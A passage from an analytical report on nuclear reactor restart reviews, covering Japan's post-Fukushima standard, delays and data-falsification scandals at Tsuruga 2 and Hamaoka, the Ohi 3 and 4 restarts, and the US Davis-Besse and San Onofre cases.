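Most other operators also missed their deadlines. *Current Status of Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2026), a table kept by the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF), gives the date each facility became available. Among the 12 reactors that have restarted, only Ohi 4 met the deadline in Yamanaka's list, by two weeks. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 7 had fuel in its core when its deadline passed in October 2025, but it had never restarted. Its owner, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), began removing the fuel that month, and the U.S. Energy Information Administration reports that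 the restart has been delayed to 2029 or 2030.

These missed deadlines make the backfit rule look stronger, since the NRA enforced it against reactors that were already earning money. They also show that "full" relicensing was incomplete at first, because Sendai 1 ran for more than four years without a facility that the NRA considered part of the standard.

### The record by late 2026

On August 7, 2026, Japan had 33 operable reactors, according to JAIF. Owners had applied to restart 25 of them, and the other eight had never entered the review. Of the 25, the NRA had approved 18, refused one (Tsuruga 2), and not yet decided on six. Fifteen of the approved reactors had returned to commercial operation. In September, the owner of Hamaoka 3 and 4, two of the six awaiting a decision, withdrew its applications, leaving four.

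Restarted reactors still have to stop for periodic inspections, so they are not always running. In mid-September, 11 were operating, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2 nuclear reactors* (2026), an Associated Press report.

Owners have scrapped 21 of the 54 commercial reactors Japan had before the accident. Ten of those were at the two Fukushima plants. Of the other 11, nine produced less than 600 megawatts each, about half the output of a typical large reactor. An owner has to spend heavily on a seawall or backup facility whatever the reactor's size, so the new standard probably made many small, old units uneconomic. Their age was also a disadvantage, because the revised law generally limited reactors to 40 years, with one possible extension of 20. The standard helped remove these reactors without safety reviewers having to reject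 them.

When the reviews began in 2013, the NRA expected each to take about six months, but none did. The times below, based on JAIF's dates, run from application to installation permit and from permit to commercial operation.

| Reactor | Applied | Permit | Months to permit | Commercial operation | Further months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takahama 1 | March 2015 | April 2016 | 13 | August 2023 | 88 |
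| Sendai 1 | July 2013 | September 2014 | 14 | September 2015 | 12 |
| Genkai 3 | July 2013 | January 2017 | 42 | May 2018 | 16 |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 | September 2013 | December 2017 | 51 | April 2026 | 100 |
| Onagawa 2 | December 2013 | February 2020 | 74 | December 2024 | 58 |
| Shimane 2 | December 2013 | September 2021 | 93 | January 2025 | 40 |
| Tomari 3 | July 2013 | July 2025 | 145 | planned for 2027 | not known |

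The median time to a permit for the 18 approved reactors was 42 months, seven times the original expectation. This figure understates the wait because it leaves out reactors still under review, including Tomari 1 and 2, which have been waiting since the first day of the new standard.

Politicians were also too hopeful. In June 2013 the governing party expected the NRA to confirm the safety of existing reactors within three years, according to Power Magazine's *Japan Adopts Nuclear Safety Standards, Readies to Screen Reactors for Restart*. Three years after the rules took effect, the NRA had approved seven reactors. A later government promised to speed up the restart of nine reactors by the winter of 2022 and seven more by the following summer. It missed that target, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan*.

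### Where the time went

Part of the delay arose because the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) had a backlog of applications to review. By March 2014 eight companies had applied for reviews of 17 reactors, according to Fuketa (2014), in *Topics on Current Nuclear Regulation in Japan*. The NRA was also supervising the clean-up at Fukushima and had begun reviewing fuel plants. It added 18 reviewers in September 2013, which brought its staff to 545, according to its *FY2013 Annual Report*. A merger with a technical support body in March 2014 took the total above 1,000, but not all of the new staff worked on restarts.

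Time in review also includes the months an operator spends surveying, recalculating and redesigning. At Tomari 3, Hokkaido Electric Power spent years trying to show that a fault on the site was not active. JAIF's dates do not separate that work from the time reviewers took to read it. It is fair to attribute most of the 145 months to the standard, since a narrower one would not have covered the fault, but wrong to attribute all of them to a slow regulator.

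After the permit, much of the delay came from construction. Takahama 1 received its permit faster than Sendai 1 but then took more than seven years to return to commercial operation, because it was over 40 years old and needed extensive work. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 lost time because the NRA barred TEPCO from moving fuel at the plant from 2021 until December 2023. The NRA imposed the ban because of serious security failures, including an employee's use of a colleague's identity card to enter the control room. This delay came from safety regulation, but it was part of the NRA's supervision of TEPCO after the permit rather than the restart review.

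Courts caused shorter interruptions. In March 2016 a district court ordered Takahama 3 and 4 to stop, and a higher court lifted the order a year later. The Hiroshima High Court stopped Ikata 3 twice, from December 2017 to September 2018 and from January 2020 to March 2021. The NRA had already approved all three reactors, so these orders do not explain the long reviews. In 2021 another court blocked Tokai 2 because of inadequate evacuation plans, which the NRA had not reviewed. That order has not yet kept the reactor from running, because its owner does not expect to finish the safety work until December 2026.

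Local governments also have to consent to a restart, by custom rather than by law. Kagoshima prefecture consented two months after Sendai received its permit, while Niigata prefecture did not consent to restarting Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 until late 2025.

At Sendai, local consent came while the NRA was still reviewing the construction plan, so it probably added little to the total time. The long delays at Tomari 3, Shimane 2 and Onagawa 2 built up mostly before the permit. Courts and local politics are therefore a poor explanation for the gap between six months and 42 months. They matter more to the time between permit and restart, where their effect is hard to separate from that of construction.

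### Tsuruga 2: a fault that could not be ruled out

Japan Atomic Power stopped its Tsuruga 2 reactor, on the Sea of Japan coast, in May 2011 after finding signs of leaking fuel. Under a cause-specific remedy, the company would have replaced the fuel, worked out why it leaked and restarted the reactor without a review of the site's geology.

Before the new requirements took effect, the old agency had already concluded that fractures in the rock beneath six plants, including Tsuruga, needed further investigation. In 2013, an expert panel set up by the NRA concluded that a fracture under Tsuruga 2 was probably an active fault. The company disagreed, and in November 2015 it applied to restart the reactor.

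In early 2020 NRA reviewers noticed that the company had rewritten descriptions of rock samples in its drilling records. It had originally described material in some samples as unconsolidated, or loose, but now called it consolidated. The change mattered because loose, crushed material can be a sign of recent movement on a fault. The company said it had updated the records using microscope analysis and had not meant to deceive anyone, but it had replaced the original observations in dozens of places without making that clear. The NRA suspended the review, resumed it, and stopped it again in 2023 after finding more errors.

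On November 13, 2024, nine years after the application, the NRA refused permission because the company had failed to rule out that a fault near the reactor was active and ran beneath it. The altered records had delayed the review by years and damaged the company's credibility, but they were not the formal ground for refusal, and unaltered records might well have led to the same result.

This was the clearest success of the broad review. Reviewers found a potentially disqualifying hazard unrelated to the reason the reactor stopped, and the burden of proof settled the case when the evidence remained unclear. They also caught changes that made the evidence look more favourable, whether or not those changes were deliberate, because they could compare the records with an earlier version they held.

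### Hamaoka: meeting the test by choosing the sample

The NRA had no such advantage at Hamaoka. The plant stands in the area where seismologists expect a very large earthquake along the Nankai Trough, so the design basis ground motion was central to the review. A higher figure could have required costly reinforcement and caused further delay. Chubu Electric Power, which owns the plant, applied to restart unit 4 in 2014 and unit 3 in 2015.

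Calculating the ground motion involves simulating many possible earthquakes, and the result depends on the conditions used in the simulation. Chubu told the NRA that it generated 20 sets of seismic waves and chose the set closest to the average as the "representative wave", a method that seems to guard against picking a convenient result. According to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026), employees first chose the wave they wanted, then selected 19 others so that it would be closest to the average.

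The wave that Chubu submitted therefore passed the stated test. A reviewer who recalculated the average of the 20 sets would have found that the representative wave was the closest to it. But the employees had gamed the test and deceived the NRA by leaving out other sets, which the NRA never saw. This made the shaking look weaker than the company's own calculations might have shown.

A committee of outside lawyers examined 225 suspect assessments of ground motion and found improper conduct in at least 208. It could not judge the other 17 because too few records survived, according to 张 (2026), in *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别*, a Chinese-language report from Xinhua. The committee found that the falsification began in 2012 or earlier. Senior managers dismissed concerns that staff raised internally in 2019 and 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka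 units* (2026).

The length of the review seems to have contributed to the manipulation. The committee found no direct link between it and the company's two most senior leaders, but management had made an early restart a key business target and harshly reprimanded the permit team for taking so long. A slow, demanding review gives reviewers time to find problems, but managers can spend those years pressing their staff for a way through it.

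A narrower test might not have prevented the misconduct. In August 2009 an earthquake shook Hamaoka 5 beyond some of its design limits, and the reactor shut down. Kyodo's *2009 quake may have prompted data rigging by central Japan nuclear operator* (2026) quotes an unnamed source as saying that the manipulation may have begun then, in an effort to restart that reactor. If so, Chubu first used these methods to get past a restart test prompted by the earthquake, before the full standard existed. But the claim rests on one source, and the committee did not date the practice that far back.

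The NRA learned of the problem from a whistleblower more than a decade into its review. It investigated for months, and Chubu publicly admitted the problem on January 5, 2026. The Associated Press says the NRA suspended its review in December, while Renewable Energy Institute's *Japan's Nuclear Power Targets from Impossible (2030) to Hardly Achievable (2040)* dates the suspension order to January 14.

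On September 14 Chubu announced that its president and chairman would resign and that it would withdraw both applications. It submitted the withdrawal papers on September 25, according to Japan Today's *Chubu Electric withdraws applications for Hamaoka nuclear reactors restart*. The company still hopes to restart the reactors and plans to apply again after reforming itself. Under a complete standard, it would then have to prove its whole case again to reviewers who have good reason to distrust every number in it.

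Chubu expects to record a special loss of 380 billion yen after the data scandal (*Chubu Electric to Book 380-B.-Yen Special Loss after Data Scandal*, 2026). In late November it sent the government an improvement plan and announced action against seven former executives, including requests that some return part of their pay (*Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal*, 2026). On December 1 Japanese media reported that NRA officials had rated the misconduct at the most serious of four levels. The NRA is expected to penalise the company before the end of the year.

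A loss of that size may deter other companies, but only if they think someone will find out. One improvement would be for the NRA to run its own calculations instead of checking the operator's. Kotaro Tatsumi, a Communist member of parliament, proposed this on November 24, and the NRA declined, according to *規制委が独自解析を/浜岡データ不正 辰巳議員要求/規制委は実施否定* (2026), a report in the party's newspaper, Akahata. Independent analysis of every important result would need many more specialists and could slow the reviews further. A regulator could get some of the benefit with less work by choosing the simulation conditions itself, or by requiring the operator to register them before seeing the results.

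### What the long shutdown cost

Japan replaced most of the lost nuclear power with imported gas, coal and oil. Kyushu Electric raised its prices and still lost more than $2 billion a year while its reactors were idle, according to Katsuta. By August 2015 operators had also spent about 2.4 trillion yen (roughly $24 billion at his exchange rate) on safety measures, which, unlike the extra fuel, provided lasting protection.

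Higher electricity prices may also have caused deaths. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied this in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019). After the shutdown, prices rose more in the regions of Japan that had relied more heavily on nuclear power. The economists used these differences to estimate how much people cut their electricity use when prices rose. They then tested whether deaths in very cold weather increased more where prices had risen more, as expected if people were heating their homes less.

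"Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle", a 2019 working paper, estimates that higher electricity prices caused at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014. Its data covered 21 large cities with 28% of Japan's population, so the national total could be considerably higher. Even the figure for these cities slightly exceeds the 1,232 deaths the paper attributes to the evacuation around Fukushima, and it concludes that stopping nuclear power killed more people than the accident.

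While prices were changing, the government was also urging people to save electricity, with different targets in different regions. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found in *Energy Saving May Kill* (2023) that these campaigns also increased deaths, especially on very hot days, because people used less air conditioning. Their result supports the general claim that saving electricity can be dangerous, but it also makes it harder to say how many deaths the price changes caused.

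A comparison with deaths from the 2011 accident also leaves out the accidents that the shutdown may have prevented. Preventing accidents is the purpose of a safety standard, but the number prevented is very hard to estimate. The halt probably did more harm than good if another severe accident was very unlikely under the old rules. It was easier to justify for Tsuruga 2 if that reactor does stand on an active fault.

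The study's estimate of deaths is limited evidence about the restart standard, because it covers 2011 to 2014 and nobody could apply under the new rules until July 2013. Even if every review had taken the expected six months, the first reactors would have returned in early 2014 at the soonest, so most of the period would have looked the same. The deaths are evidence of the harm from halting an entire industry while the government writes a new standard. The study did not measure the harm from the much longer reviews that followed. That harm probably fell over time as reactors returned and people adapted, but a delay of 42 months instead of six could still have caused deaths in a cold winter.

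A long halt can also make the restart less safe. By the time Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 was due to start, TEPCO had not run a reactor for almost 14 years. About 60% of the people it planned to put in charge of units 6 and 7 had never operated one, according to Nuclear Engineering International, so the company trained them on simulators and at other plants. Unit 6 began generating power on February 16, 2026, then stopped while engineers investigated its generating equipment. It started again on March 22 and entered commercial operation on April 16.

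## Ohi 3 and 4: the same reactors restarted under both standards

Kansai Electric Power has restarted Ohi 3 and 4, on the Sea of Japan coast in Fukui prefecture, under both standards. The reactors started up in July 2012 under provisional criteria aimed at what had failed at Fukushima. They stopped in September 2013 and did not run again until 2018, after the NRA had reviewed them against the complete new standard. Differences between plants explain much of the variation among Japan's restarts, but they cannot explain the gap between these two restarts of the same reactors.

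Both reactors had stopped for scheduled inspections, unit 3 on March 18, 2011, and unit 4 on July 22, according to World Nuclear News' *Ohi reactors cleared for restart*. The 2012 test was therefore a cause-specific remedy for an accident at another plant. It resembled an extent-of-condition review in that the government was checking other plants for Fukushima's weaknesses.

### Emergency measures and stress tests

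On March 30, 2011, the old regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), ordered all operators to prepare for a total loss of power. They had to provide mobile generators, pumps and written procedures, and in June NISA also required communications equipment and machines for clearing rubble.

At Ohi, Kansai Electric put generators 33 m above sea level. Drills suggested that staff could connect them in 1.3 hours, before the batteries ran out at five hours. Staff could also begin pumping in seawater after 11.5 hours, before the plant's own cooling water ran out at 18.7 hours. NISA inspected the site to check these arrangements, according to the economy ministry's point-by-point assessment of April 9, 2012.

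The stress tests then estimated how far an earthquake or tsunami could exceed the plant's design before the fuel was damaged. Engineers calculated how much shaking each piece of equipment could withstand, then found the level at which the surviving equipment could no longer cool the fuel. At Ohi, that level was 1,260 gal, 1.8 times the design basis ground motion of 700 gal. For a tsunami, they examined the height of the equipment and the routes by which water could enter, and found a limit of 11.4 m.

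These results came from the first of two planned stages. The first stage did not cover what staff could do after fuel damage. The Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate body that checked NISA's work, called the first stage an important step and asked for the second to follow quickly. Its chairman had said the first stage was not enough. In a written reply to Kyoto and Shiga prefectures, the ministry interpreted this as a comment about continuing safety improvements and maintained that a restart required only the first stage.

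### The provisional criteria

Prime Minister Yoshihiko Noda had planned to decide on restarts using the stress tests alone. On April 3, 2012 he changed his mind and told NISA to draw up provisional standards, according to Asahi Shimbun's *Government sets new safety standards for nuclear power plants*. Fukui's governor had asked for such a standard as a condition of restart, Firstpost reported. Noda and three of his ministers adopted the criteria on April 6:

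- the operator had already taken specified measures to stop a loss of all power from turning into an accident;
- the government had confirmed that an earthquake and tsunami like those at Fukushima would not damage the fuel;
- the operator had a plan for further improvements and had committed itself to meeting future rules promptly.

The first criterion contained 16 measures, 14 of which applied to Ohi's type of reactor. The third criterion covered much of the more expensive work. Kansai Electric could restart the reactors before raising the breakwater, a job it planned to finish by March 2014. It had until March 2016 to install filtered vents, larger batteries, permanent generators on high ground and an earthquake-isolated emergency office. Until then, if a tsunami flooded the existing command post, 49 people would direct the response from meeting rooms beside the control room.

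Because reactors had to stop for inspection after 13 months, Kansai Electric could run both reactors for the full 13 months without most of these protections. The ministry could not yet order a backfit, so it relied on administrative guidance and quarterly progress reports. It also warned that unjustified delay would count as a failure to meet the third criterion. Kansai Electric completed some of the work on time. In May 2013, inspectors from Shiga and Kyoto confirmed five improvements due by that March, including tools for connecting emergency power cables.

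Kansai Electric carried out the stress tests, NISA reviewed them by February 13, 2012, and the Nuclear Safety Commission confirmed that review on March 23. Noda and the three ministers declared on April 13 that Ohi met the criteria, then sought local consent. They gave final permission on June 16, after the mayor of Ohi and the governor of Fukui agreed.

### Did the government write the criteria to be passed?

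The timing made the criteria look suspicious. The Japan Times (2012) reported criticism that the ministers had drafted them in three days and declared them met a week later. Asahi Shimbun pointed out that operators had already taken the immediate measures in 2011 and needed only a plan for the longer-term ones.

The ministry replied that the ministers had only reorganised a year of technical work by NISA and outside experts, much of it done in public, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency had found NISA's method consistent with its own standards. This reasonably answers the charge of haste but not the other charge, because if the criteria only rearranged existing measures and test results, the ministers could know before adopting them that Ohi would pass.

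The tsunami figures are the best evidence that the test was chosen for convenience. A plant had to withstand either a 15 m tsunami or one at least 9.5 m higher than originally expected at its site. The ministry added 9.5 m to Ohi's original expected height of 1.9 m and got 11.4 m, exactly the limit that NISA had accepted in February. The match could have arisen without any such intent, because the tsunami at Fukushima had exceeded that plant's design height by 9.5 m, and Kansai Electric may have used the same figure when waterproofing its buildings.

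The tsunami height used as the starting point is harder to defend. A reassessment during the stress tests had raised the expected tsunami at Ohi to 2.85 m, according to the ministry's own briefing slides of May 1, 2012. Adding 9.5 m to that gives 12.35 m, above the plant's limit. The physical danger may have been small, since the ministry knew of no nearby plate boundary that could cause a tsunami like Fukushima's, and past tsunamis in the area had reached only about 2 m. But the plant passed this part of the test because the ministry used the older figure.

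Critics also objected to who was judging the reactors' safety. CNIC, a Japanese anti-nuclear group, complained that three members of NISA's expert hearing on the stress tests, including its chair, had conflicts of interest. Osaka, which set eight conditions for restarting reactors, objected more broadly that politicians should not judge safety, particularly before the official accident inquiries had reported.

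### The uncertain cause and the feared power shortage

Katsuhiko Ishibashi, a seismologist, challenged the diagnosis behind the criteria at a meeting of Shiga prefecture's expert panel on May 1, 2012. The government had concluded that the tsunami disabled Fukushima's safety systems and that the earthquake had probably left the important ones working. Ishibashi pointed out that this was only an inference. A small crack in the cooling system would also have fit the measurements, and nobody could inspect the damaged reactors to rule it out. He wanted stronger earthquake protection before any restart.

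Ishibashi also doubted that a margin of 1.8 was as safe as it sounded. The government had compared it with Fukushima, where the shaking was about 1.1 times the design level. But an earlier earthquake at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa had produced 1,699 gal, almost four times the design figure of 450. A NISA official at the meeting accepted that the agency could not rule out a small leak at Fukushima, and agreed that the design earthquakes needed review. This was a serious problem because the government was applying a cause-specific remedy before it had settled what the cause was.

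The main argument for restarting was a possible electricity shortage in the coming summer. Assuming no power station broke down, the ministry forecast that Kansai Electric's region could be 16.3% short of electricity if the weather was as hot as in 2010, even after allowing for established savings. By comparison, the shortfall around Tokyo and in north-east Japan had been about 10% the previous summer, when the government ordered large users to cut consumption.

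A summer shortage could have justified a summer restart, but the government wanted the reactors to run for the full 13 months. The ministry said it was also worried about the cost of imported fuel, which it expected to rise by about 3 trillion yen a year nationally if no reactors ran. Noda argued that running the reactors only in summer could not protect people's livelihoods, according to Fukui Prefecture (2012). These costs were real, but they would have been an equally good reason to restart almost any other reactor in the country. The shortage made the decision more urgent but did not strengthen the evidence that the plant was safe.

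### When the new rules arrived

The reactors were still running as the NRA prepared to introduce its full standard in July 2013. In March, the NRA decided to find out how far they already met the new rules, rather than take the strictest approach and stop them on the day the rules took effect. Kansai Electric submitted its own assessment on April 18.

Kansai Electric planned to add several protections by the end of June, including extra pumps to cool the core and containment, and a water cannon to limit the spread of radioactive material after an aircraft crash (its April 2013 summary describes both). In a supplementary report in May, the company listed tornadoes, internal flooding and a nearby fault among the subjects it still had to analyze.

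The NRA's evaluation, dated July 3, focused on new or changed requirements and those most important to safety. It found nothing that would cause immediate "severe safety issues", according to *Japan's Ohi-3 And -4 Get Go-Ahead For Continued Operation* (Dalton, 2013). The reactors could therefore keep running until their inspections in September, about two months after the new standard took effect. But the evaluation did not count as approval. NRA officials told Fukui prefecture in a briefing that the company would have to demonstrate compliance again in the full review.

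As a practical compromise, the NRA checked for urgent dangers without treating the 2012 decision as permanent. The reactors ran safely until September, but this is only weak evidence that the provisional criteria were adequate, because severe accidents are rare even at plants with poor defences.

### What the full review added

Kansai Electric applied in July 2013, and the NRA approved the reactors' basic design in May 2017. During the review, the company raised the design basis ground motion from 700 to 856 gal, assuming that three nearby faults would move together. The government had considered the same possibility in 2012 and estimated 760 gal, but it left the official figure at 700 because the plant could survive 1,260.

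The new figure was still well below 1,260 gal, so it did not invalidate the stress test, but it changed what the company had to prove. The stress test estimated the level of shaking at which the fuel would be damaged, with some equipment already lost, whereas the design basis does not allow any safety equipment to be lost.

The review also covered the other hazards listed in the standard, including volcanoes and intruders, according to the NRA's record of the points it checked at Ohi. As at other plants, the backup facility for terrorist attacks did not have to be finished before restart.

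| | 2012 restart | 2018 restart |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Provisional criteria based on Fukushima | Complete 2013 standard |
| Design basis ground motion | 700 gal | 856 gal |
| Final safety decision | Prime minister and three ministers | NRA |
| First submission to approval | Under 8 months | 46 months |
| Major work left for later | Higher breakwater, filtered vents, emergency office | Backup facility for terrorist attacks |

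The times in the table cover different stages. The first runs from Kansai Electric's stress test report in October 2011 to the ministers' permission. The second ends with the design permit and leaves out the construction plan and inspections that followed, so the full process took longer than the time in the table.

The reactors were idle for about four and a half years. Dividing the ministry's forecast of 3 trillion yen a year equally among the 50 reactors Japan had in 2012 gives 120 billion yen a year for these two. That is only a rough guide to the extra fuel cost, since fuel prices changed and the Ohi units were larger than average. The company also had to pay for the new equipment.

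### The dispute after the full review

Residents began suing over the reactors in 2012, and in May 2014 the Fukui District Court barred Kansai Electric from operating them. The reactors were already idle, and the order was not final while the company appealed. On July 4, 2018, with both units running again, a high court overturned the order and found that the company had not underestimated the size of a possible earthquake, according to The Japan Times (2018).

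A separate case in Osaka challenged the NRA's permit for the reactors. To estimate how large an earthquake a fault could produce, seismologists use an average relationship from past earthquakes. Some earthquakes are larger than the average predicts, and under the NRA's guidelines, reviewers had to consider this variability. On December 4, 2020, the Osaka District Court revoked the permit because the NRA had not considered whether to add a margin to the average. This was the first time a court had revoked a permit issued under the new standard.

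The plaintiffs had not asked for a temporary injunction, so the reactors could keep running, according to World Nuclear News' *Japanese court rejects safety approval of Ohi units*. The government appealed on December 17, and the NRA removed the disputed clause from its guidelines in June 2022.

The Osaka High Court reversed the ruling on May 28, 2026, as Jiji Press' *Osaka High Court Backs Safety Approval for Oi N-Reactors* (2026) reported. The court held that the clause had not required the NRA to consider an extra margin, and that Kansai Electric had allowed for variability by using cautious values in its calculations. The permit's legality had been in doubt for more than five years, even though the NRA had spent almost four years reviewing the design. The NRA had to examine the earthquake risk under a complete standard, but judges could still disagree about what the standard required.

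Less than two months later, the Kyoto District Court rejected another suit, by about 3,400 people, seeking to stop the reactors. They argued that the risks from the plant's foundations had been underestimated and that traffic could hinder an evacuation (Jiji Press' *Japan Court Nixes Suit Seeking Halt of Oi Nuclear Plant* (2026)). Evacuation is outside the NRA's remit, so even a flawless review would not have addressed the second argument.

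## Davis-Besse and San Onofre: how far a restart review must reach

Two American cases fall between Ohi's provisional criteria and Japan's complete standard. At Davis-Besse in Ohio, the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, made the owner search well beyond the part that had failed. At San Onofre in California, the owner proposed a much narrower remedy, which opponents argued amounted to a change in the plant's licence.

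### A cavity in the reactor vessel head

The fuel in a pressurised water reactor sits in a steel vessel closed by a lid called the reactor vessel head. Nozzles through the head hold the equipment that moves the control rods. The cooling water contains boric acid, which corrodes ordinary steel if it leaks out. After operators found cracked nozzles at another plant, Oconee, in 2001, the NRC told the owners of all pressurised water reactors to report on the condition of their nozzles.

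FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company shut down Davis-Besse on February 16, 2002, to refuel it and inspect the nozzles in the reactor vessel head. On March 6 employees discovered a cavity where acid from a leaking nozzle had eaten away the head. The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) reports that only the thin stainless steel lining held back the reactor's coolant over an area of about 16.5 square inches. FirstEnergy concluded that the nozzle had probably been leaking for six to eight years.

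On March 13 the NRC issued a *confirmatory action letter*, which records what an operator has agreed to do about a safety problem. FirstEnergy could not restart the reactor without the agency's approval. It also had to preserve pieces of the damaged head as evidence, find the root cause and check the rest of the cooling system for similar corrosion. The company decided to replace the head with an unused one from Midland, a cancelled plant in Michigan.

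Under a cause-specific remedy, the new head and a way to catch leaks earlier might have been enough. FirstEnergy's account of the physical cause was not certain, but NRC staff called it plausible and thought it good enough to go ahead with the replacement.

The NRC's *Approval to Restart the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2004) summarises FirstEnergy's own analysis of why the damage went unnoticed for so long. The analysis blamed managers who put production first and did the minimum that regulations required. Staff had not completely removed the acid from the head or inspected the metal where it had collected, and they had tended to treat symptoms instead of causes. The same managers and procedures were responsible for the rest of the plant, so a new head gave little assurance about anything else.

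### The restart checklist

In April 2002 the NRC set up a special oversight panel for Davis-Besse under Manual Chapter 0350, its procedure for plants that shut down with serious performance problems (since reissued as NRC, 2023). The panel published a restart checklist that August and revised it three times as it learned more about the plant. The final version had 31 items under seven headings.

| Heading | Items | Example |
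|---|---|---|
| Root causes | 2 | Why the organisation missed the corrosion |
| Equipment | 6 | The emergency cooling sump |
| Programmes | 9 | The system for reporting and correcting faults |
| Organisation and human performance | 2 | Whether changes in management were working |
| Readiness for restart | 4 | Whether operators were ready to run the plant |
| Licensing issues | 7 | Missing X-ray records for a weld on the new head |
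| Confirmatory action letter | 1 | Completion of every commitment in the letter |

Only eight of the 31 items on the checklist dealt directly with the new head or with resealing the containment building afterward. Most of the others amounted to an extent-of-condition review, a search for the same fault or root cause elsewhere. FirstEnergy looked for acid damage on everything in the containment that a leak could have reached, and in every system that carried boric acid. NRC inspectors found that the staff doing this work were poorly trained and had no criteria for what counted as acceptable. FirstEnergy had to fix both problems before the NRC would accept the results.

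The NRC rejected FirstEnergy's first root-cause analyses of its management as too narrow because the company had not looked hard enough at engineering or the corporate office. FirstEnergy eventually produced seven assessments, covering subjects such as quality assurance and its safety review board. It also checked whether each safety-related system could do what it was designed to do.

That last review came close to an inspection of the whole plant, which is hard to avoid when the root cause is a lack of attention to safety. It was still not full relicensing, because inspectors checked equipment against the plant's existing design and licence, and the checklist did not include reconsidering questions such as how large an earthquake the plant should withstand.

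### Faults that a new head would have left in place

FirstEnergy found two serious faults in the emergency cooling system that were unrelated to boric acid. If a large pipe breaks, emergency pumps first inject clean water from a storage tank. When the tank runs low, operators switch the pumps to recirculating the spilled water, which collects in a sump at the bottom of the containment.

On September 4, 2002, the company determined that loose insulation and paint unsuited to accident conditions could block the screen over the sump. A blockage could have stopped both of the plant's supposedly independent emergency cooling systems, because they drew on the same sump. It could also have stopped the sprays that remove heat and radioactive iodine from the containment atmosphere. The unsuitable paint had been there since the plant was built.

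The second fault, discovered that October, was in the high-pressure injection pumps. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Davis-Besse's Forgotten Fix* explains that these pumps lubricate a bearing with the water passing through them. Clean water from the tank would not harm the bearing, but debris from the sump could wreck it. Tests confirmed that the pumps would fail fairly quickly. This flaw in the original design had gone unnoticed for about 25 years.

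In some accidents, pressure could also have kept the pumps from pushing any water forward while they ran, which can damage a pump. According to the NRC, FirstEnergy fitted each pump with an extra line that let some water circulate.

The NRC later estimated that, in the year before the discovery, the damaged head, the sump and the pumps together had raised the risk of core damage by 6 in 1,000. The agency calls an event a "significant precursor" to an accident if the probability is at least 1 in 1,000.

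Most of that risk came from one sequence of events. The NRC put the chance of a large break in the head that year at 3%. If it happened, there was a 20% chance that debris would disable the sump, and then an 80% chance that operators could not recover. Multiplying these gives 4.8 in 1,000. The numbers are rough. The NRC relied partly on expert judgement about the cavity, and the total rose to several in 100 under some other assumptions about the sump.

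Replacing the head by itself removed most of the calculated risk, because a sound head makes a large break very unlikely. With normal rates of pipe breaks, the NRC's risk estimates ranged from a few in a million to several in 100,000 for the sump fault, and were a few in a million for the pumps.

The better argument for the wider search is that another rare failure could become likely without anyone noticing, as had just happened with the head, and the plant would then need its emergency cooling. It is less clear that only a restart review could have found both faults. The NRC was already studying blocked sumps at similar reactors, so it might have dealt with that fault eventually. The pump flaw had gone undetected through 25 years of ordinary inspections and is the strongest example of a fault that a simple repair would have missed.

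### Two years and $605 million

FirstEnergy told the NRC on November 23, 2003, that Davis-Besse, its programmes and its staff were ready, apart from a few well-defined jobs. The two sides planned to meet on December 18 to discuss a restart, but equipment and operating problems delayed the meeting. NRC inspectors also found weaknesses that the company's own assessments had missed. The meeting took place on February 12, 2004, after FirstEnergy had made further corrections and changed some of its managers.

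The delay shows why the panel did not rely on the operator's declaration. FirstEnergy had strong reasons to want an early restart, but it may also have believed it was ready. Inspectors checked whether it was by watching the control room and other work around the clock.

The NRC approved the restart on March 8, 2004, almost 25 months after the shutdown. By then it had held more than 70 public meetings about the plant, according to an NRC briefing book (2004). It had accepted the modified injection pumps less than four weeks earlier.

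*Davis-Besse stirs again* (2004), an editorial in Ohio's Toledo Blade, put the cost of the shutdown at more than $605 million, including the new reactor head, the pump repairs and a new leak-detection system. It is unclear how much of the time and money went on the wider search, since FirstEnergy would have had to shut the plant for some months to replace the head anyway.

FirstEnergy could restart its reactor before solving every problem. Inspectors still found deficiencies in its system for correcting faults, but judged them acceptable for a restart because the company had promised more improvements. A change in a company's attitude to safety is particularly hard to prove while its reactor is idle and everyone is watching. The NRC therefore ordered annual outside assessments of operations, engineering, fault correction and safety culture for five years. It also required an inspection for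 leaks midway through the next operating cycle.

The special panel closed in May 2005, according to the NRC's *0350 Oversight Panel for 2005* (2005). Nuclear Engineering International reported that the agency later found FirstEnergy had met the terms of the order. These conditions let the NRC allow a restart without treating the March 2004 evidence as final.

The checklist covered FirstEnergy's failures but omitted the NRC's, though the agency's inspectors had also missed the corrosion. The Toledo Blade complained that the NRC had let the plant run for several months out of concern for the company's finances and had then promoted some of the managers involved.

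### San Onofre's new steam generators

Southern California Edison had a different problem at San Onofre, near San Clemente. The plant's two working reactors, units 2 and 3, each had two steam generators. Hot, radioactive water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes in each generator and boils the clean water around them. A worn tube can therefore leak radioactive water from the reactor's cooling system.

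Edison replaced all four generators between 2009 and 2011, after nearly 30 years of service. The new ones, from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, each had different internal supports and 9,727 tubes, 377 more than the old design. NRC rules let an operator change equipment without amending its licence if the change stays within certain limits. Edison decided its new generators were close enough to the old ones to qualify.

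On January 31, 2012, less than a year after unit 3 had returned to full power, radiation alarms alerted operators to a leaking tube, and they shut the reactor down. In each of its generators, Edison found more than 150 tubes that had worn against their neighbours, and more than 100 of those had lost at least 35% of their wall thickness. The operator must plug tubes with that much wear, which takes them out of service.

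Edison traced the wear to *fluid elastic instability*, in which fast-moving steam makes tubes vibrate more and more violently. The tubes moved in a direction nobody had previously seen in generators of this kind. Unit 2, already shut down for refuelling, had the same design but only one pair of tubes with this type of wear. Edison attributed the difference to tiny variations in manufacturing. Mitsubishi had actually built the badly worn generators closer to the specifications than Unit 2's.

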